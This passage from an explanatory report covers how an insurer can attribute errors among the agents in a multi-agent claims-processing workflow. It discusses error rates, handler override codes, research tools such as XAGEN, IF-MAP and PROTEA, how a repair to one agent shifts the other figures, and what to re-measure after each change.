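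One advantage of the accuracy correction is that it still works when the mix of errors changes. Suppose experts traced their 40 errors last summer, when each agent caused half. The method would then have put extraction's share at 60%, ten points too high. Subtracting ten points from today's 52% gives 42%, which is wrong, while the accuracy correction still gives 30%. The correction works only if the method is as accurate on today's extraction errors as it was on last summer's, and likewise for policy errors.

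### Errors per opportunity

Suppose the extraction agent handles all 1,000 claims, but a fixed rule settles the question of cover for simple policies, so the policy agent handles only 500. With the experts' counts, the rates are:

| Agent | Errors | Claims handled | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 30 | 1,000 | 3% | 1.5% to 8% |
| Policy | 70 | 500 | 14% | 9% to 26% |

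The policy agent caused a little over twice as many errors but had nearly five times the error rate. An agent with only ten errors in 50 claims would have a higher rate than either. The traces list which agents ran on each claim, so the insurer can count exactly how many claims each agent handled.

The intervals are wide because most of the weighted errors come from seven reviewed agreements, and they don't account for any mistakes by the experts. The intervals for error counts overlap, at about 15 to 80 for the extraction agent and 46 to 128 for the policy agent. The intervals for error rates don't overlap, so the evidence that the policy agent is less reliable per claim is stronger than the evidence that it causes more errors in total.

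Errors are sometimes better counted per fact than per claim. If the extraction agent reads six facts from each of 1,000 claims and makes 30 errors, its error rate per fact is 0.5%. The rate per fact is useful for comparing two extraction agents, and the rate per claim is useful for estimating how many customers an agent's errors affect. Both rates leave out harmless mistakes, such as the misread date in case 2042, because the insurer traced only wrong recommendations.

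An agent's rate also depends on what it receives from the others. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, try to separate an agent's own decline from what it inherits:

r = max(0, Δh − Σ w × Δh of each earlier agent)

Here Δh is how far an agent's score, assigned by a language model, falls below its score in a reference run. The weights w, fitted from earlier runs, estimate how much of each preceding agent's decline carries over to this agent. If the policy agent's score falls by 0.5, and the extraction agent's fell by 0.6 with a weight of 0.5, then r is 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.2.

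Yu and colleagues used these scores to choose which agent should receive extra retrieved documents. Compared with no retrieval, this raised accuracy on question-answering tasks by an average of 19 percentage points and increased the amount of text processed by 16%. That comparison alone doesn't show how much of the accuracy gain came from choosing the right agent.

More simply, the insurer can use its adjudicated claims to calculate the policy agent's error rate separately for claims with correct inputs and claims with incorrect ones.

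### What handlers can add when they override

The handler in case 2041 wrote "Pipe burst on 3 April, after cover began". A person can interpret that easily, but nobody can count free text across thousands of claims without reading it. A short list of reason codes makes the overrides countable:

| Handler's reason | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| A fact about the claim is wrong | Extraction agent, or the document itself |
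| The policy terms are wrong or misread | Policy agent, or the policy database |
| The facts and terms are right, but the recommendation doesn't follow | Recommendation agent, or a handoff |
| I know something that isn't in the file | The information the workflow receives |
| The recommendation is reasonable, but I'm making an exception | Nowhere |

The last two codes keep the insurer from looking for an agent error where there may be none. Many of the overrides in the university security centre, such as those about students' network tunnels, would fall under the fourth code.

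The handler can also mark which intermediate output was wrong. If the screen lists "date of loss: 4 March", "cover begins: 15 March" and "not covered", the handler can click on the date of loss and change it to 3 April. This takes a few seconds and gives the investigator a step to check and a correction to test by replay. If the screen showed only "not covered", the handler would have to mark the policy agent's finding, even though the error was in the date.

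Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *XAGEN*, built a tool with this kind of marking. They first interviewed 12 people at their own company who work with multi-agent systems. At least nine had technical jobs, and two were subject experts with little AI background. One interviewee asked, "Which agent should get what credit for this particular task?" Another described the frustration of not knowing whether an error came from an agent or from the code that edits its output before the next agent receives it.

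XAGEN turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools. A user can open any part, comment on its output, edit its instructions and run the workflow again. A language model also grades each output "yes" (1), "unsure" (0.5) or "no" (0), taking users' earlier comments into account. The flowchart shows each part's average grade over time.

Eight people from the same company then tried to improve two workflows that the researchers had deliberately set up badly, one for designing a web page and one for writing a literature review. The participants rated XAGEN above a combination of raw logs and a commercial monitoring tool on all four of the study's measures, including understanding and usability. Of the three features, they liked the flowchart most and rated the comment feature, the one closest to what the insurer needs, least useful. Wang and colleagues attribute this low rating partly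 to the 20-minute sessions, which left too little time to revise a workflow repeatedly.

The study measured only people's opinions, so it doesn't show that they found the right agent more often or more quickly. The average grades on the flowchart come from a language model that has read users' comments, so they aren't error rates, and a mistaken comment could lower an agent's later grades.

Handlers' marks have similar problems. The handler was wrong in 30 of the insurer's 70 overrides, which means many marks would point to agent errors that don't exist. Another 70 of the 110 estimated agent errors are on claims where the handler agreed with the agent and left no mark. The adjudicator should therefore fill in the same codes and marks for every agent error found among the agreements.

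### Finding patterns across many traces

The insurer can use an error rate of 14% to decide which agent to examine, but not what to change. Grouping similar errors can help with that. OpenAI and the consultancy Slalom published a worked example for a workflow that processes orders for electric cars, in which an orchestrator assigns work to specialist agents for areas such as pricing, supply and regional rules.

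All the orders and traces are synthetic. The example began with 1,000 simulated orders, of which 992 left a usable trace, and analysed them like this:

1. An evaluation tool checked each run on five points, such as whether the right specialists took part and whether the evidence supported the final decision.
2. A program condensed each trace into a short text with the type of order, the handoffs, the findings and the outcome.
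3. A clustering algorithm grouped the problem runs whose texts were similar, and the groups were ranked by how common and how severe they were.
4. For each type of order, the analysis compared a group's share of the runs with its share overall.
5. For the top-ranked group, a formula scored which earlier events a person should inspect first.

For the insurer, the fourth step might show that misread dates make up 30% of errors on storm claims but 10% of all errors. That ratio of 3 is a reason to check whether storm claims differ in some way, such as using a different form.

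The score in the fifth step is a weighted sum:

suspect score = 0.4 × proximity + 0.3 × frequency + 0.2 × bridge + 0.1 × role

Proximity measures how close an event is to the point where the workflow flagged a problem, and frequency measures how often the event recurs across the group. Bridge measures how far the event connects different parts of the run, and role measures how plausibly the agent or tool involved relates to the problem. OpenAI warns that the score is "not proof of causality". Because proximity carries 40% of the weight, the score would tend to rank step 4 of case 2041 above step 1, where the wrong date originated. An agent that runs on every claim also has more chances to score highly on frequency.

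The example demonstrates the procedure well, but its orders are synthetic, so it can't show how common these patterns are in a real business. The algorithm can also only find patterns in details that the condensed text includes. If the insurer left out the date format, no group could form around British dates. OpenAI recommends checking a sample of the automated grades by hand and tracking the patterns by model and prompt version.

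### The agent with the most errors may not be the best one to repair

Mao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-MAP*, tested whether the agent responsible for the most failures is also the best one to improve. They used six workflows for coding, question answering and maths, all running on a small model, Qwen3-8B. They improved the prompt of each agent in turn and measured the gain, then checked which agent each selection method would have picked:

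| How the agent was selected | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.85 |
| By one of six attribution or debugging methods | 1.96 to 3.30 |
| By IF-MAP | 3.81 |

IF-MAP makes up to ten small changes to each agent's prompt, reruns the whole workflow after each one, and estimates how strongly the final result responds. Attribution helped, and on one set of coding tasks the best attribution method chose agents slightly better than IF-MAP did. But on another set, AgentRx's choice of agent gained 0.16 points, while a random choice would have gained 2.85. The researchers had to adapt the attribution methods to rank agents, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

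An agent can cause many errors that are hard to prevent. If most of the policy agent's 70 errors come from vague policy wording, a better prompt may fix only five of them, while separate boxes for day and month on the claim form might prevent 25 of the extraction agent's 30.

### How a repair changes the other figures

Suppose the insurer tells the extraction agent to write "date unclear" instead of guessing. Extraction errors fall from 30 to 5. But the policy agent has never received "date unclear", so it treats the date as missing and recommends refusal. Its errors rise from 70 to 100. Including the ten errors that have no single responsible agent, the total rises from 110 to 115, even though the extraction agent makes far fewer errors.

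*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can happen in systems of machine-learning models, including one that detects cars and pedestrians. Improving one model sometimes made the later models worse, even after the researchers retrained them. One person Wang and colleagues interviewed had the same experience with agents: "Fixing one issue often introduces unpredictable problems in new use cases." *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, reports that almost all methods still improve one component in isolation.

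Fixing one agent can also make another, unchanged agent look worse. If the ten errors with no single responsible agent are all like case 2046, fixing the extraction agent leaves the policy agent solely responsible for them. The policy agent's error count then rises from 70 to 80 and its rate from 14% to 16%, even though it makes the same mistakes as before.

Handlers also adapt. If the insurer tells them that the policy agent is the weak point, they may check its findings more carefully and the dates less. In the experts' table, handlers caught ten of the 30 extraction errors. If they now caught only four, a count of disagreements alone would suggest that extraction errors had fallen by 60%, while the number that handlers missed would have risen from 20 to 26.

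Tuning the agents to match past decisions would replace their 110 errors with the handlers' 100, raising accuracy only from 89% to 90%. If the insurer instead tuned them to the adjudicator's answers for the 70 disagreements, the agents could keep the 30 answers they got right and make only the 70 errors they share with the handlers, which would raise accuracy to 93%. To remove the shared errors too, the insurer would have to adjudicate more of the agreements.

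### What to measure again after each change

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), which examined a system that writes captions for images, recommends measuring a repair's effect both on individual inputs and on the quality of the whole system. For the insurer, that means measuring more than the agent it repaired:

| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| An agent's prompt, model or tools | Every agent's error rate, and the total of wrong payments and wrong refusals |
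| Which claims an agent handles | The number of claims it handles, and its rate for each type of claim |
| What handlers see or what the insurer tells them | How often they catch seeded errors, and agreement on claims with the recommendation hidden |
| Any repair that removes a common kind of error | The attribution method's accuracy on newly traced errors |

The last row matters because the errors that remain after the repair may be harder to trace. If the misread dates were easier to trace than the other extraction errors, the method's 80% accuracy on extraction errors will no longer hold, and any correction based on that figure will no longer be valid.

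The insurer should run the old and new versions on the same adjudicated claims. *PROTEA* (Kawamura, Waki and Tateno, 2026) describes a Sony tool that does this. It scores each agent's output, suggests a new prompt, and reruns the whole workflow on a fixed set of test cases after each accepted change. When developers chose the changes, the accuracy of a document-inspection workflow rose from 64.3% to 83.9% on a few dozen documents.

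They also tested a fully automatic version on five simple workflows, and reran each workflow unchanged to see how much its score varied by chance. Four of the five improved on that baseline. But the gains are probably overstated, because the tool revised the prompts and measured the result on the same query, and the comparison used the tool's best score. The insurer should therefore set aside some adjudicated claims for testing repairs, and not use them to choose or write one.

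Old claims can't show how handlers respond or whether new kinds of claim cause trouble, so the insurer also needs a fresh random sample of live claims, including those where the handler and the recommendation agreed. Confirming a small improvement takes a large sample. The insurer would need about 770 randomly chosen, adjudicated claims for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the extraction agent's error rate from 3% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level. It would usually need fewer if it ran both versions on the same claims.
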